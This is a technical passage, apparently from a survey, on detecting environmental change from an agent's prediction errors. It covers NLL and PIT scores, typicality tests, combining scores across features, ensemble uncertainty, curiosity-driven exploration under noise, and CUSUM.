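A Gaussian prediction can match the noise's mean and variance exactly and still accept observations the noise would never produce. Suppose a screen shows one of eight known black-and-white pictures, chosen at random at every step, and each pixel is white (1) in four pictures and black (0) in the other four. The best Gaussian for each pixel has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Each known picture then has a z of +1 or −1 at every pixel, and an excess NLL of zero.

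Every other black-and-white picture gets the same score, so the score would not rise if a ninth one appeared. This is because the prediction contains no information about which pixels go together. Improving the variance estimate would not help, since the variance is already correct. A uniform grey screen would get the lowest NLL of all, even though it is not one of the eight pictures.

Something close to this happened in an experiment by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, who trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was followed by the identical image, and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. After a 1, the network predicted high variance across most of the image, so these pairs became no more rewarding than the predictable ones. That is a success for a curious agent, but a change detector with the same prediction would probably miss an unfamiliar symbol drawn in the same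 part of the image.

Predicting a distribution with the right shape fixes this. If the model can recognize the pictures, it can predict a discrete distribution over them. Each known picture then has a probability of about 1/8 and an NLL of about 2.08, close to the entropy. The model must also reserve some probability for anything else, or a ninth picture would have an infinite NLL. With 0.001 reserved, a ninth picture has an NLL of 6.9 and an excess of about 4.8, while the excess for known pictures stays near zero.

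If the outcomes are hard to list, the model can predict a mixture, a weighted sum of several Gaussians with one near each cluster of outcomes. The entropy of a mixture has no simple formula, but the agent can estimate it by drawing samples from the prediction and averaging their NLL.

A different approach replaces the score with a tail probability. The probability integral transform (PIT), which *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) credits to Dawid (1984), is the predicted probability of a value no greater than the one observed:

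u = F(y)

Here F is the cumulative distribution function of the prediction. If the prediction is right, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the noise. A value very near 0 or 1 means the observation was unexpectedly low or high, so the agent can raise an alarm when 2 × min(u, 1 − u) falls below 0.0027. For Gaussian noise, this matches the ±3 rule, and the false alarm rate stays at 0.27% even when the noise is skewed or heavy-tailed.

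If any single outcome has positive probability, F jumps at that value and u is no longer uniform. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) gives the usual correction, the randomized PIT, which picks a random point within the jump. In the earlier example, z is 0 on 99% of steps and 10 or −10 on the rest. With the correct distribution and the randomized PIT, a large value triggers the alarm only 27% of the time, which brings the alarm rate back to 0.27% of all steps.

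The PIT also extends the calibration check on z² by testing the shape of the prediction as well as its width. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) explains how to read a histogram of u from held-out data. A U shape, with too many values near 0 and 1, means the predicted distributions are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. A flat histogram doesn't show that the predictions are sharp. The clock model that missed the alternation between even and odd steps could have a flat histogram if it predicted the right two-peaked distribution, but it would still detect half-unit jumps poorly.

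The PIT can miss unlikely readings that fall between the peaks of a predicted distribution. Suppose a pixel is always close to 0 or close to 1, with equal probability and a standard deviation of 0.05 around each. A reading of 0.5 is ten deviations from either peak, but half of the predicted probability lies below it, so u is 0.5 and the reading looks ordinary, even though its excess NLL is about 49. An agent can combine the two measures by estimating how often the model's own samples would have an NLL at least as high as the observed one. This is also a tail probability, so one threshold works for every shape of noise, and it catches readings that fall in gaps. However, estimating a probability of 0.0027 with any accuracy takes several thousand samples per prediction.

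### Typicality tests and why they fail

Scores can be too low as well as too high. Suppose a television showing 10,000 pixels of static, averaging out to grey, breaks and shows uniform grey. Every z is 0, so the NLL is the lowest the model can give. The total excess NLL for 10,000 independent pixels should be near zero, with a standard deviation of 71, but the grey screen's total is −5,000. An alarm that responds only to high scores would not go off.

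Researchers came to this problem through generative models, which learn a distribution over whole images. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) examined a puzzling earlier result. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images, even though it never generated anything like a house number.

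They proposed that a familiar image should have a typical likelihood, not a high one. Their test averages the NLL over a batch of images and flags the batch if that average is too far above or below the model's entropy. For a single image and a Gaussian in d dimensions, the distance is ½|d − Σz²|, the absolute value of the total excess NLL. They estimated the entropy as the average NLL of the training images, which worked much better than using samples from the model. To set the threshold, they repeatedly drew batches from held-out images and measured how far each batch's average NLL was from the estimated entropy.

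With the CIFAR-10 model, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten, while flagging about 1% of batches from CIFAR-10 itself. But it failed in other cases:

- A model trained on photographs of celebrities' faces gave nearly the same range of likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images, so no threshold could separate them.
- After training on pictures of clothing, one type of model (PixelCNN) led the test to flag only 1% of batches of 25 images of letters. With another type (a variational autoencoder), the test flagged 99% of pairs of the same images.
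- The CIFAR-10 model failed on CIFAR-100, a similar set with other categories of object. Even with 150 images per batch, the test flagged only about 20% of batches.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain how such failures can occur with a simple identity. When new data come from a distribution Q:

average NLL = KL divergence from Q to the model + entropy of Q

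The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra NLL from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones, so it is the part that measures change. The entropy of Q depends only on how varied the new data are. If the new data are simple enough, their low entropy can outweigh a large divergence. A typicality test accounts for the entropy of the old data but not that of the new data, so it misses any change in which a drop in entropy cancels the divergence.

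For example, suppose the television's reading now averages 9.95 above the old mean and varies with a standard deviation of only 1. The average squared error is 99 + 1 = 100, as before, so the average z² is still 1 and the average excess NLL is still 0. The KL divergence has risen by ln 10, about 2.3, and the entropy has fallen by the same amount. The change in the rule doesn't affect the average score, but it is visible in z itself, which is now always close to +1.

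Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, offer a different explanation. They found that normalizing flows, the type of model trained on CIFAR-10 in the house-number example, learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that are not specific to the training images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also attribute the failure to the models. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from a distribution of animals and vehicles, so a perfect model would give it a probability of zero.

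Zhang and colleagues show that a small modeling error can make impossible images more likely under the model than familiar ones. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 impossible ones. A model that moves just over 1% of its probability to the impossible images makes each of them more likely than any familiar image. Its average NLL on familiar data worsens by only about 0.01, which an ordinary check of model quality would barely detect. On this account, typicality tests sometimes work because they compensate for a known error of the models, not because the typical set is special.

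Recent evidence suggests that entropy plays a large role. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added faint random noise to the house-number images, which raises their entropy without making them look more like animals or vehicles. As the noise increased, the likelihoods went from ranking the two sets in the wrong order to separating them almost perfectly. In a second experiment, they replaced each image with pure noise, made stronger for images less similar to the training set, and detection was about as good as before. The likelihood evidently depended on how noisy the input was, while the separate measure of similarity supplied the information about content.

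The dispute matters less for the clock and the television than for photographs. A Gaussian gives some probability to every value, so the distributions under the old and new rules always overlap, and even a perfect model can have the balancing problem that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe. They point out that likelihood ratios avoid it. If we score the same data with a second model, the entropy of the new data cancels from the difference between the two NLLs. It is hard to choose the second model, which should represent what the data might look like after a change.

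Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score based on one observation, some changed distributions produce exactly the same scores as the original. In one of their examples, two independent Gaussian quantities start to share the same sign, while their sizes stay as before. If the static on two televisions began to rise and fall together in this way, the sum of their z² values would keep the same distribution. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) proposes a test that can catch some of these changes. It checks whether the values left after removing everything predictable still look like white noise, meaning they are unrelated to one another.

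Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise the more basic objection that a density depends on how the data are represented. Rescaling leaves the excess NLL unchanged, but a nonlinear transformation stretches some regions and compresses others, which can reverse the ranking of two observations. The PIT is an extreme case because it gives every value a density of 1 and an NLL of 0, so a typicality test accepts everything. An alarm on the PIT works only because someone has decided that the ends of the range are suspicious. An agent that predicts in a learned internal code instead of in pixels also relies on a choice about what counts as suspicious, though nobody made that choice deliberately.

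*LACToS* (2026) applies typicality to regions within an image, and *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes it among the methods in a benchmark on brain recordings. The original test by Nalisnick and colleagues uses a single entropy for the whole training set. For an agent that spends half its time on the clock and half on the television, that entropy would be 1.42, and the average surprise from either source would differ from it by 2.3. An agent with a predictive model can remove this gap by subtracting the entropy of each prediction separately.

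### One changed feature among thousands

An observation usually has many features, such as pixels or joint angles, and the agent has to combine their scores. Adding them up can hide a large error in a single feature. With 10,000 independent features, the sum of z² averages 10,000 under noise, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 10,000), or about 141. If one feature has an error of five standard deviations, its z² is 25 instead of an average of 1, which adds 24 to the sum. That is about a sixth of the sum's standard deviation, and noise alone puts the sum at least that far above its average on over 40% of steps.

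The alternative is to use the largest |z| and correct the threshold for the number of features. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate equally among the features. For a total of 0.27% per step, each of the 10,000 features is allowed 0.000027%, which puts the threshold at about 5.14 deviations. A single error of five deviations would narrowly miss this threshold. But only about 0.6% of ordinary steps have an error that large in any feature, so it stands out far more in the maximum than in the sum. If the feature's mean has permanently shifted by five deviations, its error will exceed the threshold on about 44% of later steps.

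The maximum is much worse than the sum at detecting small changes spread over many features. If every feature shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, the sum rises by 900, which is more than six of its own standard deviations. An alarm based on the sum then goes off almost every time, while one based on the maximum, with the same false-alarm rate and a threshold of 5.14, goes off on only about 0.7% of steps.

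*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010) compares both kinds of test and a third called higher criticism. Higher criticism counts how many features exceed each of a range of thresholds and compares the counts with those expected from noise alone. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 features shift by three standard deviations. The sum rises by 450, or 3.2 of its own standard deviations. The number of features beyond ±3 rises from about 27 to about 52, which is almost five standard deviations. As a rough guide for large numbers of features, a test like the maximum is enough when about 10 or fewer of the 10,000 have changed, higher criticism also works well up to about 100, and the sum is the better choice above that.

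An agent seldom knows in advance how many features a change will affect, so it makes sense to run a sum and a maximum together, each with half of the permitted false alarms. This covers both changes to many features and changes to few, and raises the threshold for the maximum only from 5.14 to 5.27 deviations.

Some systems make the opposite trade-off. *Dreamcatcher* (2026), which selects parts of a video stream to remember, divides each channel's error by a scale estimated from earlier errors, caps the result and averages over all channels. It also sets a lower limit on the scale so that a channel with almost no past error can't produce very large scores. The cap protects the average from a few extreme values, but it also limits each channel's contribution. If only one channel in a thousand has changed, the average can rise by no more than a thousandth of the cap.

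These calculations assume that the features' errors are independent, and in images they usually aren't. If the 10,000 pixels moved in 100 groups of 100 identical pixels, the standard deviation of the sum would be about 1,414 instead of 141, and a threshold based on 141 would produce frequent false alarms. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) describes a robot that divides each prediction error by its predicted standard deviation, then computes the Mahalanobis distance between the result and a set of reference errors recorded during normal operation. This distance accounts for both the spread of the errors and the correlations between them.

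Correlation between features never pushes the Bonferroni threshold's false alarm rate above the permitted level, though it makes the threshold stricter than necessary. The shape of the noise matters much more. A threshold of 5.14 deviations assumes a Gaussian tail at a point that one feature should pass about once in 3.7 million readings, and few agents have enough data to check that. With slightly heavier tails, at least one of the 10,000 features would exceed the threshold far more often than intended. The agent can avoid the Gaussian assumption by recording the largest |z| at each step over a long stretch of unchanged data and setting the threshold from those records. This requires only enough steps to estimate a 0.27% tail, and it also accounts for the correlations.

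## Separating noise from ignorance

All of these thresholds rely on the model having enough experience to predict well. In an unfamiliar room, the agent's network has to extrapolate both the mean and the variance from other rooms. If it predicts a reading of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and the actual reading is 4, z is 4 and the agent gets a false alarm.

The denominator is too small because it includes only the noise variance. The predicted mean may also be far from the true mean, and the average square of that gap, V, adds to the expected squared error. The denominator should therefore be the noise variance plus V, so that z² averages about 1 wherever the rule has stayed the same. In a familiar room, V is close to zero and the noise variance alone is enough.

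### The variance of an ensemble

A single network gives no reliable estimate of V, because it learned its variance from errors in regions where it had data. The usual solution is a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. It combines the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The networks learn nearly the same mean where data are plentiful, but may disagree where there are no data. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, although their advantage seems to narrow once the individual networks are well calibrated.

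Suppose that network m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². To treat the ensemble as one prediction, imagine picking a network at random and drawing a reading from its Gaussian. The mean of such readings, μ̄, is the average of the networks' means. For any distribution, the average square equals the variance plus the squared mean, so readings from network m have an average square of σₘ² + μₘ². Averaging this over the networks and subtracting μ̄² gives the variance of the whole:

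total variance = average of (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ̄²

The average of μₘ² minus μ̄² is the variance of the means, so:

total variance = average predicted variance + variance of the means

*Fully Heteroscedastic Count Regression with Deep Double Poisson Networks* (2024) gives the usual interpretation. The average predicted variance stands for noise, and the variance of the means, or ensemble disagreement, stands for ignorance. The standardized error becomes:

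z = (observation − μ̄) / √(total variance)

Entropy splits in a similar way. The entropy of the combined prediction is the average entropy of the networks plus a term for their disagreement, so excess NLL accounts for ignorance if it is computed from the combined prediction rather than from one network.

### A television, an unfamiliar room and a shifted clock

Suppose an agent has five networks. For the television, they predict means of 0.2, −0.1, 0.1, −0.2 and 0, and each predicts a variance of 100. The means average 0 and their squares average 0.02, so the disagreement is 0.02. For the unfamiliar room, they predict means of 3, −2, 5, 0 and −6, each with a variance of 1. These means also average 0 and their squares average 14.8, so the disagreement is 14.8. For the clock, the networks predict almost the same time, with a disagreement of 0.0001 and a predicted variance of 0.01. The clock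 then jumps by 0.5.

| Case | Noise | Disagreement | Total variance | Error | z, noise only | z, total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 100 | 0.02 | 100.02 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unfamiliar room | 1 | 14.8 | 15.8 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Shifted clock | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

An alarm based on raw error would go off for the television, which is random, and one based on disagreement between the networks would go off for the room, which is unfamiliar. Only an alarm based on the error divided by the total predicted standard deviation would single out the clock, which has changed. That ratio is large when the networks all make nearly the same prediction, with low predicted variance, and the prediction is wrong.

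Disagreement between the networks shows only that a situation is unfamiliar. The agent computes it before the reading arrives, using networks trained on old data, so it cannot show that the clock has jumped. Disagreement would rise only if the change led the agent into unfamiliar situations, or after the networks began retraining on the new readings.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) splits a model's expected loss into the disagreement between models, the models' average entropy, and a bias, which is the gap between the models' combined prediction and the truth. An agent can compute the first two from its models alone, but estimating the bias takes outside information. A change of rule shows up in the bias, so an agent still has to compare its predictions with what happens, however well it measures its own uncertainty.

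Using the total variance makes the detector less sensitive where the agent knows little. If the readings in the unfamiliar room had shifted by 5 the day before, z would have moved by only about 1.3. This seems right, since the agent had not yet learned a rule for that room that the change could break.

Five networks give only a rough estimate of V. If their means and the true mean were all independent draws from the same distribution of plausible values, the squared distance between the true mean and μ̄ would average 1.2 times the variance of that distribution, while the disagreement among the five networks would average only 0.8 times it. Multiplying the disagreement by 1.5 would correct for this. But networks with the same design and training data are unlikely to be independent draws, so measuring the correction is safer than deriving it from that assumption.

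*CLEAR* (2025) points out that most work adds the two variances with equal weight. If a method underestimates noise and overestimates ignorance, a single constant can't correct the total. A detector scaled this way would raise false alarms about the television and miss changes in rooms it had visited only a few times. CLEAR adjusts both the ratio of the two variances and their overall scale. An agent could do the same by fitting a separate weight for each variance on held-out data, provided the data include some rarely visited places.

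### Objections to the split

Several papers argue that the two variances do not measure separate things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared many estimators and found that the noise and ignorance components were highly correlated, although it used only two classification datasets. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that noise estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as ignorance estimates did, and that ignorance estimates were about as good as noise estimates at predicting where human annotators would disagree. The paper concludes that nobody can separate noise from ignorance exactly.

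The same paper cites an argument that the split fails even in linear regression. The simplest linear model, a constant, shows part of the difficulty. When an agent estimates a mean from n independent readings with noise variance σ², the estimate has a variance of σ²/n, so the measure of ignorance depends on the noise. After 100 readings of each, V would be 1 for the television and 0.0001 for the clock, although the agent has studied both equally. Raw disagreement is therefore a poor measure of familiarity. The ratio of disagreement to noise is better, because it is 1/100 for both, compared with 14.8 in the unfamiliar room.

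This correlation does little harm to the denominator. The total here is σ²(1 + 1/n), and z is correct however we divide that total between noise and ignorance. The split matters more to a curious agent, which needs to know which errors it can learn from. A change detector would be less reliable if disagreement stayed low in unfamiliar places, because the total would then be too small.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) describes "epistemic collapse", in which measured ignorance shrinks as networks get larger. It also shows that a finite ensemble of classifiers cannot produce some combinations of noise and ignorance. When the classifiers are highly confident, the noise term must exceed the ignorance term. Larger ensembles reduce the problem. This limit comes from the arithmetic of class probabilities, so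 it doesn't apply to Gaussian predictions, whose means can differ by any amount regardless of their variances. But large Gaussian networks could still agree too much for other reasons, such as extrapolating in the same way.

Other objections are conceptual. Noise is supposed to be the uncertainty that more data cannot reduce, but what counts as noise then depends on the kind of data and the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model that tracks additional hidden variables can turn apparent noise into structure. *JUCAL* (2026) makes a similar point about measuring additional features, as with the camera that films the flick of the coin.

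*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that ignorance isn't always reducible. Suppose an agent has watched a clock all summer and doesn't know whether it adjusts itself for winter time. The agent is ignorant of a fact that no number of summer readings will reveal. Five networks trained on those readings would probably all predict that the clock will carry on as before. When it goes back an hour, their confident, shared prediction will be wrong, and the change alarm will go off even if the clock has followed one rule all along. The alarm would still be useful, since the rule the agent had learned no longer works, but it only detects departures from what the networks learned, which aren't always changes in the world.

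*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes part of the confusion to using two words for several quantities. It separates how uncertain a model is, how well it predicts, and how much the data vary. In change detection, the total variance is the model's uncertainty, the errors show how well it predicts, and the noise estimate is supposed to match the spread of the data.

Alamri and colleagues defend the split by arguing that the two kinds of uncertainty follow from choices about the model and its loss, and don't need a separate definition. If an agent will use one of its five networks but hasn't decided which, their disagreement counts as ignorance, but if it will always use all five together, the same disagreement is part of the entropy of one combined prediction. They also mention a 2026 paper by Sale and colleagues, which defends the distinction and attributes its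 problems to the current mathematics.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) answers a critique that many estimates of ignorance are incomplete because they leave out bias. It accepts the point about bias and proves that the spread of a calibrated model's beliefs cannot reveal that bias. But it argues that people can still trust such a model locally, where its estimated ignorance matches its actual errors. This is enough to set the predicted variance in a change detector's denominator, since the detector is meant to find the bias.

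The most direct approach is to build a model that estimates ignorance and noise separately. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses ensemble variance for ignorance and a separately learned measure of ambiguity for noise. The variance tracked the model's mistakes. The ambiguity measure tracked disagreement between human annotators, but only on datasets that recorded it. The result shows that separation is possible with the right supervision, but agents usually lack it. An agent watching a television, for example, gets no record of annotators' disagreement.

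*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) proposes testing the separation by varying noise and ignorance independently and checking that each estimate responds only to its own cause. An agent's designer could add known noise to one sensor and, separately, withhold most of the data about one room. The added noise should raise the predicted variance, and the missing data should raise the ratio of disagreement to noise.

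### Agents that subtract the predicted noise

Researchers have mostly tested these ideas on curious agents. The experiments below measure exploration by counting places visited or points scored in environments whose rules stay fixed. They can therefore show that a signal doesn't respond to noise, but not that it would respond to a change in the rules.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, the published version of the 2021 work, used a single network that predicts a mean and a variance. Their "aleatoric mapping agents" earn this reward, summed over the features of the observation:

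reward = squared error − η × predicted variance

Here η sets how strongly predicted noise reduces the reward. The network trains on the NLL with its logarithmic term multiplied by λ, which the authors call the uncertainty budget. If S is the average squared error, this loss is lowest when the predicted variance is S/λ. Setting λ to 1 therefore gives the correct variance, and a smaller λ exaggerates it. At this optimum, pure noise earns an average reward of S(1 − η/λ). The authors' tuning results can be compared with this formula:

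| Environment | η | λ | Expected reward for pure noise | Result without television | Result with television |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (new states visited) | 1 | 0.1 | −9S | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 10 | 0.9S | 44 | 3 |
| Mario (greatest distance) | 2 | 1 | −S | 616 | 715 |
| Mario | 2 | 10 | 0.8S | 1,092 | 451 |
| Mario | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5S | 568 | 516 |

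In Mario, the television did the most damage at the setting where the formula predicts the largest reward for noise. In MiniGrid, a set of simple mazes, predicting the correct variance should have been enough, yet the agent visited only 5 new states. The network evidently predicted too little variance, which the authors attribute to MiniGrid's sparse observations. They set λ to 0.1 to compensate, and raised negative rewards to zero in case the variance was then too large.

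These adjustments are reasonable for exploration, but they make the predicted variance unsafe to divide the error by. If a network trained with λ = 0.1 reached its optimum, its predicted standard deviation would be √10, or about 3.2, times too large. The clock's jump of five standard deviations would then score only about 1.6.

The handwritten-digit experiment described earlier involved no actions, but in the MiniGrid tests the agent could trigger the noise. When it chose an otherwise useless action, random values replaced about half of its next observation. An agent rewarded for squared error explored well without this noise but visited far fewer states with it, while the aleatoric mapping agent was almost unaffected.

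An agent rewarded for disagreement within its ensemble also coped with the MiniGrid television, but an agent using random network distillation did not. This is probably because distillation rewards unfamiliar observations, and random values keep producing new ones.

In Mario and the Atari game Space Invaders, Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action that filled the next frame with random photographs. Their pixel-based agent then outperformed all the alternatives, including ensembles. Without that action, random network distillation and inverse dynamics curiosity, which predicts only features relevant to the agent's actions, did better. In Mario, the ensemble agent performed considerably worse when uniformly random pixels replaced the photographs.

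Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that estimates of ignorance fail when the television can show very many new images. This fits the σ²/n formula. Disagreement about the average image should shrink as the networks train on more static, but it starts higher when the noise is greater, and every member has to average out the randomness in its own training. This is less of a problem for a change detector with an ensemble, because extra disagreement increases the denominator, which would lead to missed changes rather than false alarms.

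Bank Heist, another Atari game, has its own source of randomness, like the noisy television. The player drives a getaway car between banks in a maze, and the banks reappear in random places whenever the car enters or leaves the maze. The inverse dynamics agent learned to drive in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. The same agent stopped doing this when the predicted variance was subtracted from its reward.

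In Bank Heist, the pixel-based version of the aleatoric mapping agent learned to avoid police chases by robbing no banks, which left it free to explore. It covered the maze well or extremely well in four of five runs and stopped exploring in the other. Most of the other methods weren't caught by the trap but explored little, so the game is better evidence that such traps occur naturally than that they are common.

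The authors acknowledge that their method may not subtract the noise exactly, and that its variance estimates become less reliable as an agent moves further from familiar data. Unfamiliar data is also where a detector most needs a separate estimate of ignorance.

Later work keeps using similar tests. *CIG* (2026) lets agents control when a distracting region refreshes but not what it shows. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that its agent covered a whole 256 × 256 grid despite a noisy region. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) rewards estimated ignorance and subtracts a logarithmic penalty for noise. It removes the penalty when the noisy state is likely to lead somewhere informative, so an agent will still walk past a noisy television to reach a new room.

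### Agents that learn how large their errors usually are

Hou and colleagues revived Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement in a method called learning progress monitoring. The agent has a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation, and an error model, which predicts how wrong the dynamics model was before its latest update. The error model learns from a short queue of recent errors. Both work with the logarithm of the mean squared error, and the reward is:

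reward = predicted log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

The reward is the difference between two logarithms, which is the logarithm of a ratio, so halving the squared error gives the same reward, ln 2, for a clock as for a television. Once learning has stopped, the average reward for static is zero, because the error model has learned how large the errors usually are.

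The method needs an average from the error model because the previous model's error on a single observation is noisy. Hou and colleagues prove that, under a simplified model of the likelihood, the idealized reward is at least a constant times the information gained about the model's parameters, so it is zero only if the model has learned nothing. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether the proof holds without independent Gaussian noise.

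In the same digit experiment, the reward from learning progress monitoring fell to zero for both the predictable and the random pairs after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent's reward took about 400 steps, and the agent favoured the random pairs in the meantime. Another experiment compared learning progress monitoring with ensembles, random network distillation and several other methods in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. Over ten runs, learning progress monitoring covered an average of 1,348 places across three conditions, 7.6% more than the next best method. It covered more places than any other method when one wall showed static and when idling produced random photographs, but without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered observations did slightly better.

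The authors also tested the methods in MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. An additional control froze the car and returned random readings. The percentages below show how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered over five runs:

| Method | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
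| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress monitoring lost the least, but with noise it led the ensemble by only 6 points, and its results varied by ±14.6. The aleatoric mapping agent did badly even without noise. Different tuning might have helped, since its results in MiniGrid depended heavily on λ.

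On Atari games with and without noise, learning progress monitoring scored highest in four of six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and left its score in Ms. Pac-Man almost unchanged. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are extremely rare, it began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

For detecting change, this reward has the wrong sign. Suppose that the clock has many displays with the same noise, so that the mean squared error of each observation stays close to its average. The jump raises this average from 0.01 to 0.26, and its logarithm from −4.6 to −1.3. The error model still expects the old value, so the reward falls to −ln 26, or about −3.3:

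| Stage | Predicted log error | Actual log error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | −4.6 | −4.6 | 0 |
| Just after the jump | −4.6 | −1.3 | −3.3 |
| Later, if the dynamics model has learned the new time | −1.3 | −4.6 | +3.3 |
| Later, if it has not | −1.3 | −1.3 | 0 |

This doesn't contradict the proof that the reward can't be negative. The proof compares two models on the same data, while here the predicted error comes from data before the jump and the actual error from data after it.

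A curious agent with this reward would turn away from the clock when the clock changed, and return only if it happened to see that the new time could be learned. A change detector should reverse the sign and raise an alarm when the log error is far above its predicted value. For a single reading with Gaussian noise and a correct error model, the reversed reward is ln z² + 1.27, which rises with |z|, so an alarm at 3.5 would go off on almost exactly the same readings as the ±3 rule. The last row of the table shows that the signal disappears once the error model has learned to predict the larger errors, whether or not the agent has understood the change.

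*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) uses a reward that already has the right sign. The reward is the current error minus a learned estimate of the noise floor, which is the error that will remain after training. A second network, the critic, learns this floor from the world model's error on each observation just after an update.

They tested it on a 30 × 30 grid in which half the cells always showed the same 200-pixel pattern and the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the average error on the predictable cells was 1.86 with their method, 2.35 with random movement and 7.11 with a reward for raw error. Rewarding the improvement from a single update gave an error of 2.94, worse than random movement, which supports Hou and colleagues' case for averaging. The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true floor by step 400, long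 before the world model had finished learning.

This suggests an agent can learn how unpredictable something is much faster than it can learn to predict everything else. But the evidence comes from one small grid, and ensembles were not part of the comparison. The floor also includes any error the world model is too limited to remove. The method subtracts the floor without dividing by it, so the reward from the shifted clock would be only about 0.42, while the reward from the television would fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 6.

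Neither method has a separate term for ignorance. In the unfamiliar room, if the error model predicted noise of 1, the reading of 4 would produce a reversed reward of about 4.0, enough to trigger the alarm, which is set at 3.5. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward from learning progress monitoring spiked when the agent reached a region it had never seen, although the game's rules had not changed. A detector built on either method would need something like ensemble disagreement to widen the expected error in unfamiliar places.

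## Accumulating evidence and setting the alarm threshold

The ±3 alarm goes off on 0.27% of ordinary steps, or about once every 370. An agent that takes ten steps a second would raise a false alarm about every 37 seconds. Raising the threshold to ±3.9 reduces this to one false alarm in 10,000 steps, but a small, lasting shift will then hardly ever trigger the alarm.

Adding up evidence over many steps works better than judging each reading alone. Suppose a change raises the mean of z from 0 to 1. A single reading of 3 is about 12 times as likely after the change as before it. Ten readings of exactly 1, none of which looks odd by itself, are together about 148 times as likely. A real change keeps producing such readings, while a chance outlier is usually followed by ordinary readings that count against a change.

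*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys both approaches. The single-reading alarm, known in factories as the Shewhart chart, has the best chance of catching a change on the step when it happens. But it doesn't use earlier readings, so it is slow to detect small changes.

### A running sum that resets at zero

The standard way to accumulate the evidence is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which Page introduced in 1954. Let f₀ be the probability density of the score before the change and f₁ its density afterwards. At each step, the detector does the following:

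1. It computes the log-likelihood ratio, ℓ = ln(f₁(z)/f₀(z)). If the mean of z moves from 0 to δ and the noise stays Gaussian, this is ℓ = δz − δ²/2.
2. It adds ℓ to the running sum W, and sets W to zero if the result is negative.
3. It raises an alarm if W has reached a threshold h.

Before the change, z averages 0, so ℓ averages −δ²/2 and the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the change, z averages δ, so ℓ averages +δ²/2 and the sum climbs.

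Suppose the clock moves ahead by 0.1, or one predicted deviation, after the fourth reading. With δ = 1, the log-likelihood ratio is z − 0.5. The threshold here is 4.

| Step | z | ℓ = z − 0.5 | Previous W + ℓ | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
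| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 (alarm) |

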